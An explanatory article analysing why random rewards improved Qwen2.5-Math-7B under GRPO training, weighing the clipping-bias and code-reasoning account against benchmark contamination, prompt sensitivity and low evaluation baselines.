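# Why random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math: the code-reasoning and clipping explanation in "Spurious Rewards"

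## The random-reward result and how the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. The model writes answers, the program marks them, and the training algorithm makes answers with higher marks more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where marking is easy to automate. People usually assume that the marks must be accurate, because they are the only information in the training about which answers are correct.

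Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a result in *Spurious Rewards* that does not fit this assumption. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were based on correct answers.

Other groups had already obtained large gains on Qwen models from a single training example, or from questions with no answer key. In the blog post accompanying the paper, Shao and colleagues asked where the training signal comes from and how little information a reward can contain and still provide one, with random rewards as the extreme case. Their explanation is that clipping, a rule in the training algorithm, strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to reason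 in Python-style code, and its answers are more often correct when it does.

### How GRPO updates the model

Shao and colleagues trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. In each round of training, they took 64 questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and had the model write 16 complete answers, or rollouts, to each, for a total of 1,024. Each rollout then received a reward of 1 or 0.

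GRPO does not use the reward directly. It compares each rollout with the other rollouts to the same question and computes an advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

The algorithm is designed to make a rollout more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. If all 16 rewards are equal, their standard deviation is zero and the advantages are set to zero by convention, so the group has no effect on the model. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, therefore contributes nothing to ordinary RLVR.

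The algorithm applies the same advantage to every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout. For each token, it also computes a probability ratio, which is the token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout.

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of rollout $i$, and $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to that token after everything before it. At the start of a round the two models are identical and every ratio is 1. But the 1,024 rollouts serve for eight successive updates, on 128 rollouts each, so from the second update onwards the ratios have begun to drift. The objective that GRPO maximises limits how much that drift can earn. In the form that *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025)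 gives, with the clipping range of Shao and colleagues filled in, it is:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. The standard objective also subtracts a penalty for diverging from the original model. Shao and colleagues set that penalty to zero, partly because it would have confounded their analysis.

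Suppose a token had probability 0.50 when the model generated it. If its rollout has a positive advantage, the objective increases with the token's probability up to 0.60. Above that, the clipped term is the smaller of the two, so the objective is flat and the token no longer contributes to the update. If the advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.40, then stays flat below that. Clipping only limits changes that increase the objective. If updates from other rollouts have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 0.35, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the token still contributes its full gradient towards raising that probability.

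### Five rewards, five gains

Shao and colleagues kept this procedure fixed and changed only what earned a reward. They call the majority-vote and format rewards weak, and the incorrect-label and random rewards spurious. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The gains below come from the June 2025 version of the paper and were measured after 300 training steps.

| Reward | Which rollouts receive a 1 | Gain (points) | Final score |
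|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Those whose answer matches the known correct one | +29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | Those that match the commonest of 64 answers the model gave before training | +27.1 | 76.5% |
| Format | Those with a non-empty `\boxed{}` expression, right or wrong | +13.8 | 63.2% |
| Incorrect label | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | Each with probability one half, whatever it says | +21.4 | 70.8% |

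For the incorrect-label reward, the researchers kept only the training questions on which the majority answer was wrong, so that the wrong answers were ones the model was likely to produce. The `\boxed{}` in the format reward is the LaTeX command that draws a frame around a final answer, and the model's standard prompt includes an instruction to use it.

Random rewards worked more slowly than the others. At step 150, the random-reward run scored 65.0%, the format run 71.4%, and the ground-truth run 78.2%, which was close to its final score. The format run's score evidently fell afterwards, so it ranks low in the table partly because of when the measurement ended. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, random rewards had no visible effect until about step 100.

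The starting score of 49.4% may be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, with official and standardised evaluations, and found that most had under-reported how well their models did before training. Shao and colleagues used the official Qwen prompt, but the model is very sensitive to prompts. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that putting meaningless Latin placeholder text before the question raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Together, the two results suggest that much of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards is accuracy the model already had but did not show under its default prompt.

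The gain also depends on the test. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and ground-truth rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, whose questions postdate the training data of every model in the study, the rewards other than ground truth changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME exam has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little, but the drop in gains from 2024 to 2025 is large.

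The random-reward result did not carry over to most other models. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models with the same rewards, including Llama3 models from Meta and OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards, and the two OLMo models improved significantly only with ground-truth rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved even with incorrect labels, but Shao and colleagues claim clear gains for them only from the non-random rewards. The random-reward effect was strongest in the Qwen2.5-Math models.

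Later work has found that random rewards can also improve OLMo models under other conditions, though the gains vary widely from run to run. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B with random rewards. Checkpoints from before mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on curated and task-focused data, barely changed on synthetic arithmetic, while some runs from mid-training checkpoints improved a great deal. In one experiment on a fixed set of rollouts, an early mid-training checkpoint that started at 13.5% gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the best run ended at 57.0%.

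### Why random rewards should do nothing

Four of the five rewards depend in some way on the rollout's content. Even the incorrect-label reward may carry useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so rewarding matches reinforces largely sound reasoning, and that a rollout has to reach a readable final answer before it can match any label. The random reward is the only one of the set whose advantages are independent of the model's output, as Nathan Lambert, a coauthor, pointed out in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (May 2025).

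If 8 of a question's 16 rollouts randomly receive a reward of 1 and the other 8 receive 0, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The rewarded rollouts then each have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the advantages sum to zero.

Random rewards don't favour correct answers, even when the model gets many questions right. Suppose 12 of the 16 rollouts are correct. On average, 6 of those will be rewarded and 6 penalised, and the 4 wrong ones will also split evenly. Most rewarded answers are correct, but so are most penalised answers, so the upward and downward pushes on correct reasoning cancel on average.

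The same objection rules out a variant labeled "intuitive (but inaccurate)" in the talk slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025). The variant is that random rewards encourage code because this model writes code in most of its answers, so the rewards go mostly to code, but the penalties also go mostly to code.

An uneven split between rewarded and unrewarded rollouts changes the sizes of the advantages, but they still sum to zero. If only 4 of 16 rollouts receive a reward, each of those has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other twelve about −0.58. Shao and colleagues varied the probability of a reward and found that the model eventually gained about 15 to 20 points at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001, though at different speeds. At 0.001, about 98% of groups contain no reward and have no effect, which leaves roughly one active group in each round of 64. At a probability of zero, the model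 did not change, because every advantage was zero.

Any single group can still move the model. Chance may reward 8 of the 12 correct rollouts in one group and 4 of the 12 in the next, and each time the update will follow. But these pushes have no preferred direction. Because the advantage is independent of the text, the average update without clipping is the average advantage multiplied by the average gradient of the ratio:

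$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta\rho] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho] = 0$$

By this calculation, the model should drift at random and not steadily improve. A consistent gain must come from a part of the procedure that treats positive and negative advantages differently, and the clip rule is the obvious candidate. Shao and colleagues use the term "clipping bias" for the change that clipping makes to the expected update. In their experiments, the consistent gain disappeared when they removed clipping.

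### How the claim hardened

"Spurious Rewards" has not always presented this explanation with the same confidence. Lambert's post in May 2025 described the clipping test, but with smaller gains (15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for ground truth) than the present figures, which Shao and colleagues gave in June. The June abstract presented code reasoning as the distinctive behaviour of Qwen2.5-Math, did not mention clipping, and left the exact mechanism as "a topic for future work". Clipping appeared late in the body of the paper and in an appendix whose heading began with "Conjecture", along with a warning that other factors might contribute. A few pages later, however, the same appendix stated without qualification that the mechanism explains why random rewards work for these models.

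The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* reversed the order, putting clipping before code reasoning. Its abstract keeps the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points and uses the clipping bias "to explain this counterintuitive observation". Code reasoning follows as a case study of high-prior behaviour, which is behaviour a model already shows with high probability and which clipping can amplify. Shao and colleagues added that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is almost the same, but the plain-language summary beside it omits the remaining caution: "We explain this through a bias in the GRPO training algorithm".

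The June text had already used the phrase "case study" and said that code reasoning was not a complete explanation. The revision moved clipping from a conjecture in an appendix to the main explanation in the abstract. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping drives the gains, and Mao and colleagues, who had the revised paper when they wrote in September 2026, still use the word "conjecture" for the clipping explanation.

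## How often Qwen2.5-Math reasons in code, and how often it is right

Shao and colleagues expect clipping to strengthen Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of code reasoning. The model writes code in its answers, followed by the output the code would supposedly produce, although it cannot run the code.

### One answer, and how the researchers count code

"Spurious Rewards" includes an example from MATH-500 that asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) as an exact root. The model starts with the distance formula and substitutes the coordinates. It then says it will compute the result using Python and writes a short program that subtracts the coordinates and prints `math.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2)`. Below the program it writes "output: 10.816653826391969". The model generated these digits as text, one token at a time, without running the program, yet they are correct to 16 significant figures.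 Finally, it uses algebra to work out √(36 + 81) = √117 = 3√13 and gives this as its answer, which is correct.

The program contributed little here, because the algebra after it would have been enough on its own. In another example, on polar coordinates, the model has both parts of its answer before it starts the program, which it presents as a check. In a third, which requires converting 999 to base six, the model relies entirely on the invented output and answers 4323 instead of the correct 4343.

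Shao and colleagues measured how common this habit is across the benchmark by counting the answers that contain the string "python". This method is easy to repeat, but it counts all three examples the same way, whether or not the program helped produce the answer.

### Accuracy with and without code

Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct. For the answers without code, the text of the June 2025 paper gives an accuracy of 28.0%, while its table gives 35.0%. Only the lower figure fits the model's overall score of 49.4%:

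$$0.650 \times 60.9 + 0.350 \times 28.0 = 39.6 + 9.8 = 49.4$$

If the 35.0% figure were correct, overall accuracy would be 51.8%. The table's figures for the other three models are consistent with their overall scores, so 35.0% is probably a misprint. An appendix gives accuracies of 64% with code and 29% without, which also combine to about 51.8% overall.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall |
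|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% |

Only the two mathematics models were right more often when they wrote code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo2, wrote code almost every time but were right less often when they did. Shao and colleagues call these two "Bad-Code" models. Four other models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo2-7B, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct) never wrote code.

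Some of these accuracies are based on very few answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 39 of the 500 questions without code, and OLMo2-7B-SFT only 10, of which 4 were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracies with and without code come from different questions, and the model may write code mainly on questions it would get right anyway. Forcing or forbidding code tests more directly whether the code itself helps.

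### What happened to code during training

The share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing code rose to about 90% within the first 15 training steps with every reward except the random one. With random rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. With ground-truth rewards it gradually fell after the initial rise, as the model's answers in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the model learns more from accurate rewards than just to use code more often.

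They also sorted the 500 questions into four groups, according to whether the model used code before and after training. For each group $d$ they calculated a partial contribution score, the group's share of the net increase in correct answers:

$$C_d = \frac{\text{correct in } d \text{ after training} - \text{correct in } d \text{ before}}{\text{correct overall after training} - \text{correct overall before}}$$

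| Answer before → after training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language → code | 58.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Language → language | 21.4% | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| Code → code | 11.6% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Code → language | 8.6% | 2.0% | 93.9% |
| Average gain (points) | 23.5 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Questions on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B switched from language to code account for 58.3% of its average gain, or 13.7 of 23.5 points. Questions it first answered in language produced about 80% of the gain, even though they had about as much room to improve as those it first answered with code. Before training, the model had 126 wrong answers without code and 127 with it.

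The breakdown is not specific to random rewards. The 23.5 points match the mean gain of all five runs at step 150, including the ground-truth run, while the random-reward run had gained only 15.6 points by then. The score also doesn't show what caused the improvement. After switching to code, the model may have begun to answer a question correctly because the program helped, because its answer stopped repeating itself, or because it recalled a solution.

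Unlike Qwen2.5-Math, Qwen2.5-7B improved by giving up code. A reward that depends on an answer's content can favour whichever method works better for a given model, but a random reward cannot. If random rewards only strengthen a model's existing tendencies, they should push Qwen2.5-7B towards more code and lower scores.

### How much of the gain more code can explain

The published figures allow a rough estimate that Shao and colleagues did not make. Suppose random rewards changed only how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code, and left the accuracy of each kind of answer where it started. Going from 65.0% to 95.6% code would then add:

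$$(0.956 - 0.650) \times (60.9 - 28.0) = 10.1 \text{ points}$$

That is a little under half of the 21.4-point gain. Even if every answer contained code, the score would only reach 60.9%, but the random-reward run ended at 70.8%. Some answers must have become more accurate for reasons other than the switch to code. The estimate is also too high if the questions the model first answered without code are harder than the rest.

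Better formatting might explain the remaining improvement, since the marking program could read only 78.9% of the untrained model's answers under the default prompt. But more readable answers did not always mean higher accuracy. With a detailed prompt from another research group, 93.1% of answers were readable and the model scored 61.6%, while with the meaningless Latin text, 84.1% were readable and it scored 68.8%.

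### Memorised benchmark problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* offers a rival explanation, in which the model saw the benchmark problems and their solutions during pretraining and spurious rewards help it to retrieve them. The researchers, mostly at Fudan University, tested this by giving models only the first part of each problem. They checked whether the model reproduced the rest word for word, and whether its continuation contained the correct answer. These are the results when the models saw the first 60%:

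| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer | Llama3.1-8B: exact completion | Llama3.1-8B: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AMC (83) | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

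AMC is the American Mathematics Competition. The exact completions are strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500, since mathematical skill alone wouldn't let a model guess the missing wording of a question. The comparison of correct answers is weaker evidence, because Llama3.1-8B was unlikely to do well on partial problems. In this setup it scored only 1.6% on MATH-500 even with the complete problems.

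The researchers ran these tests without Qwen's chat template, the standard markers that format a question as a user message. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on full MATH-500 problems without the template and 50.6% with it. On prompts containing only 60% of a problem, the template reduced its accuracy from 53.6% to 20.2%. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent gain from training is adaptation to the template, and that it reflects recall. The first conclusion is well supported, because 72.2% is slightly above what Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards. The second does not follow from the scores alone, since the template could suppress ordinary problem-solving as well as memory.

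To rule out memorization, the researchers generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and held back 300 for testing, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones. The answers were often long decimals, so the "correct" reward gave partial credit for close answers. With that reward, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. With random rewards, it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains, which faded as the calculations went from five steps to ten.

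This result shows that random rewards do not help on every kind of mathematics, but it does not separate the effect of contamination from other causes. Long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in difficulty and format as well as novelty, and the program output that the model invents is least reliable when a calculation has many steps. Writing code could therefore help on MATH-500 and fail on long decimal arithmetic even if the model had memorised nothing.

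*Reasoning or Memorization?* rejects the code explanation, partly because the model's answers to MATH-500 changed little in training. The overlap in word sequences between answers before and after random-reward training, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.601 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the generated arithmetic. But the paper also reports that some of the answers Qwen produced from partial problems contained valid Python, which was never executed. If the training data paired benchmark problems with code solutions, writing code and recalling a solution could be the same behaviour.

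In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained with spurious rewards, and traced the recall of memorized answers to layers 18 to 20. When they restored part of those layers to its earlier weights, accuracy on a set of "leaked" MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The same change had no effect on LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaks.

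Their definition of "leaked" weakens this result. It covers any question that the model got wrong before spurious-reward training and right afterwards, so it would include questions the model learned to answer through better reasoning. In the same experiment, the model scored 78% on this set before that training, which is hard to reconcile with it having got those questions wrong.

A later test in the paper gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Yan and colleagues used a detector to flag questions that seemed to trigger recall, and weakened the relevant neurons only on those questions. The detector flagged 79 of 128 improved MATH-500 questions and none of the questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Weakening the neurons made 19 of the 128 answers wrong, or about 15%. The other 109 may depend on memory stored elsewhere or on something other than memory.

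### Changed numbers, changed wording and a newer exam

Shao and colleagues also altered benchmark questions. In the base-six question, they replaced 999 with 1000, 998 and 100. The model wrote similar code each time and got all three right, although it had been wrong about 999. It may have memorized a method for such questions, but it could not have got these results by recalling an answer to the original one.

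They then reworded the question to ask how to write a quantity of objects "using only the digits 0-5". The model recognised the task but wrote no code for 999, 998 or 100, and got only 100 wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model writes code when a question resembles training examples that came with code solutions. This is close to the contamination account, except that the model would be recalling a method for a type of question instead of a particular answer. The printed evidence is thin, since all six variants come from one problem.

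Spurious rewards produced smaller gains on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Shao and colleagues suggest that the 2025 questions are further from what the model learned in pretraining. Memorisation could also explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the 2024 questions from partial text but none of the 2025 ones. Code frequencies on the two exams would help to distinguish these explanations, but the June 2025 paper gives them only for MATH-500.

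### Random rewards on problems that had not leaked

Random rewards have improved performance on unseen problems, which contamination alone would not explain. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on synthetic logic puzzles with random rewards. Its score on the Operation section of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to require little prior knowledge, rose from 27.2% to 53.6%, compared with 82.4% after training with correct rewards. In partial-prompt tests, the model completed none of the Operation questions exactly, which suggests it had not memorized them.

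Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help when a model can already solve a type of task within a few attempts, whether or not it has seen the test. But with random rewards, scores barely changed on three other sections of KOR-Bench and fell by 12.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

Wu and colleagues' results are also hard to explain by code reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 16.7 points, even though this model is less accurate when it writes code. Shao and colleagues had claimed no clear gain from random rewards for the same model. The two groups used different training algorithms, and Wu and colleagues did not track the model's use of code, so some other habit may have been responsible for the gain.

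Models with published training data offer a cleaner test, and the results are again mixed. Mao and colleagues improved OLMo-2's performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out leaked answers. They also replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, one checkpoint went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real held-out problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. We can't infer much about a typical run from the best one, but it shows that a large gain is possible even when the training prompts contain no problem to remember.

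*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later model in the same family as OLMo-2, reports using random rewards to check for contamination. Training the base model with these rewards produced no gains, which the paper takes as evidence that test questions had been removed from the training data. This inference depends on the assumption that random rewards work by reviving memorised answers. A model with clean data could still improve, as OLMo-2 did on generated arithmetic, and one trained on leaked questions might not if its strongest habits did not lead to the right answers.

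## Forcing and forbidding code

Shao and colleagues changed how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code. They wanted to test whether code itself helps the model or whether the model just writes it on easier questions. They reasoned that if training only brings out an existing habit, other ways of bringing it out should raise the score too.

If this explanation is right, more code should help the two Qwen2.5-Math models but hurt Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, which are less accurate when they use code. Forbidding code should have the opposite effects and shrink Qwen2.5-Math's gains from spurious rewards.

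### Opening every answer with Python

Shao and colleagues first forced each model to begin its answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." This involved no training. (The follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team describes the same experiment as adding the sentence to the user's prompt, which is a weaker intervention because the model need not follow it.) The scores are for MATH-500:

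| Model | Answers with code beforehand | Usual score | Score with the Python sentence | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 8.2% | −28.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |
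| OLMo2-7B | 0% | 9.0% | 7.8% | −1.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% | −2.8 |

The rise for the mathematics models is hard to attribute to easier questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already used code on 325 of the 500 questions. If its accuracy on those stayed at 60.9%, adding the Python sentence must have raised its accuracy on the other 175 from 28% to about 71%.

But the sentence evidently does more than make the model write code more often. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 39 questions without code, and got 24 of them right. If it had switched to code and got all 24 wrong, its score would have dropped by 4.8 points, but it dropped by 19.4. Most of the loss must have come from questions on which it would have written code anyway. Some of Qwen2.5-Math's gains could also come from an effect of the sentence unrelated to how much code the model writes.

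An opening can matter even when it has no mathematical content. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), forcing Qwen3-4B-Base to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. A neutral opening would therefore have been a useful control for the Python sentence. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested several openings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that they added little, which makes it more likely that the mention of Python matters. However, those tests used a different prompt, and the model scored 63.3% on MATH-500 with no special opening, only about a point below its score with the Python sentence.

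### Rewarding the word "python"

Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward of 1 for any answer containing the string "python", whether or not it was correct, and 0 for any other answer. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. The Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the Python sentence, so the improvement does not depend on one particular opening.

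Other models improved little, but this is weak evidence that code doesn't help them, because a group has no effect in GRPO when all its rollouts receive the same reward. The Llama models never wrote code on MATH-500, so most of their groups probably received sixteen 0s. OLMo2-7B-SFT has the opposite problem. If each of its rollouts independently has a 98% chance of containing code, about 72% of its groups will receive sixteen 1s.

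### Rewarding only answers without code

To discourage code, Shao and colleagues modified three of the original rewards so that a rollout received a 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python".

With the ban, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the code explanation predicts. But the incorrect-label reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as it had without the ban, and its gains on AMC and AIME shrank but did not disappear. Ground-truth rewards also still helped. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed the same overall pattern.

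With incorrect labels, a spurious reward can produce its full gain on MATH-500 even while penalising code. Shao and colleagues suggest that the reward may still bring out other useful habits, such as less repetition. That is plausible, but it would make code only one of several ways to raise the score.

The format result is also hard to interpret because the ban trains the model to stop using code, rather than keeping code at its original level. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had stopped writing code and got only 28% of all questions right without it, its score would have fallen by about 21 points. A flat score would mean either that its answers in ordinary language improved or that it could already solve many of its "code" questions without code. We can't tell which happened from the published curves for these runs, because they show accuracy but not code frequency.

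The ban on code helped the models that are worse with code. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with the format and incorrect-label rewards alone, but with the ban it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively. Qwen2.5-7B also often did better with the ban than without it. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained about the same either way. Shao and colleagues conjecture that Qwen2.5-1.5B is better at code reasoning than Qwen2.5-7B, which would fit its 10-point rise with the Python sentence. They do not know why two models with the same pretraining data would differ in this way.

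Shao and colleagues did not apply the ban to random rewards, and doing so would have made the rewards informative. Suppose 10 of a question's 16 rollouts contain code and 6 do not. The ban gives all 10 code rollouts a 0, while a coin flip gives about 3 of the other 6 a 1. The group's mean reward is then 3/16 and its standard deviation about 0.39, so the average advantages are:

$$\bar A_{\text{code}} = \frac{0-0.1875}{0.39} \approx -0.48, \qquad \bar A_{\text{no code}} = \frac{0.5-0.1875}{0.39} \approx +0.80$$

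The model would learn to avoid code under any reward that penalised code. A cleaner test would block code while the model generates its rollouts and leave the rewards random. Without such a test, the evidence that random rewards work through code is indirect. Code becomes more common during random-reward training, and making the model write code by other means raises its score.

### Less repetition

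Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama3 and OLMo2 models do, and Shao and colleagues noticed that answers with code often avoid this repetition. They therefore tried giving a reward of 0 to any answer in which some string appeared more than 10 times, and 1 to all others. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while other models improved very little or got worse.

This reward doesn't check for code or a correct answer, but it probably still correlates with correctness, since a model stuck in a loop may never reach a final answer. It also complicates the Python experiments, because code may help partly by giving the answer a natural place to stop, after the program and its output, rather than by improving the mathematics. An experiment that varied code and repetition separately could distinguish these effects.

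Code reasoning does not explain every improvement from spurious rewards. Wu and colleagues counted how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct wrote code before and after training. Spurious rewards improved the Llama model on two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual, although it almost never wrote code on either. Wu and colleagues attribute the few exceptions to training tasks that explicitly ask for output in a code block.

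### A better score from meaningless text

Changing the prompt can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B about as much as forcing it to write code. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts. The last column shows how far each score is below the 70.8% the model reached after training with random rewards under the default prompt.

| Prompt | What it contains besides the question | MATH-500 score | Points below 70.8% |
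|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | A system message asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer | 49.4% | 21.4 |
| Math Problem | A generic assistant message and the words "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 15.0 |
| Sober | Detailed instructions on how to lay out the answer | 61.6% | 9.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | A generic assistant message, with the default instruction moved to after the question | 63.2% | 7.6 |
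| Lorem ipsum | A paragraph of Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 2.0 |

The default and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts use the same wording for their instruction. Moving it from the system message to the end of the user's message raised the score by 13.8 points, the same gain as 300 steps of training with the format reward.

The lorem ipsum prompt, Latin text that has nothing to do with Python or mathematics, beat the Python sentence by 4.4 points. Shao and colleagues warn that randomly chosen text does not always help, so this result is not typical. Qwen probably also received its usual instructions with the prompt, because its chat template adds the default system message when a conversation has none.

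It may still have made the model write more code. Shao and colleagues report what share of answers were readable for each prompt, but not what share contained code.

### How much of the gain depends on a low starting score

Chandak and colleagues argue that results like these undermine many claims about reinforcement learning. If a better prompt or sampling settings can raise a model's score without training, then training that raises it by the same amount has not necessarily improved the model's reasoning. In several of the papers they examined, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had scored in a standard evaluation.

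For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they used a starting score of 64.3%, taken from the reproducibility study that also supplied the Sober prompt. Two other reinforcement-learning papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, reported 64.8% and 63.6% for the same model. With a starting score of 64.3%, the final scores reported by Shao and colleagues would be gains of 6.5 points for random rewards and 14.2 points for ground-truth rewards. The gain from random rewards would be less than a third of the headline figure.

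A commenter on the post by Chandak and colleagues found 49% believable, because Qwen itself had reported only 55.4% with four worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues replied that this figure was for the full MATH benchmark, not MATH-500. The commenter's more serious objection was that a better evaluation might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both models should ideally be evaluated in the same way, but they knew of no released weights that would make this possible.

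Shao and colleagues also repeated the training with different prompts, using the same prompt for training and testing each time. The runs with the default, Math Problem and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar scores, although their starting scores differed by up to 13.8 points. The better prompts therefore gave the model part of the improvement before training began, which left less for training to add. Shao and colleagues similarly conjecture that prompts bring out a subset of the behaviours that RLVR can easily bring out.

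A low starting score does not necessarily mean that the marking program missed correct answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested this by scoring the same outputs twice, once with publicly available answer-extraction programs and once with a program that also read answers outside `\boxed{}`. On multiple-choice tests outside math, 82% of the gain reported for four pairs of untrained and trained 7B models came from the change in answer format. On MATH-500 and the school math benchmark GSM8K, the format effect was close to zero for programs that read only the box. Both untrained and trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the second program could read.

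Lyu studied models trained with correct rewards, so the result may not apply exactly. But it suggests that many of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unreadable answers under the default prompt had no clear final answer, rather than a correct one in the wrong place. Repetition could be one cause. In that case, a better prompt would improve the answers themselves, not just make them easier to mark.

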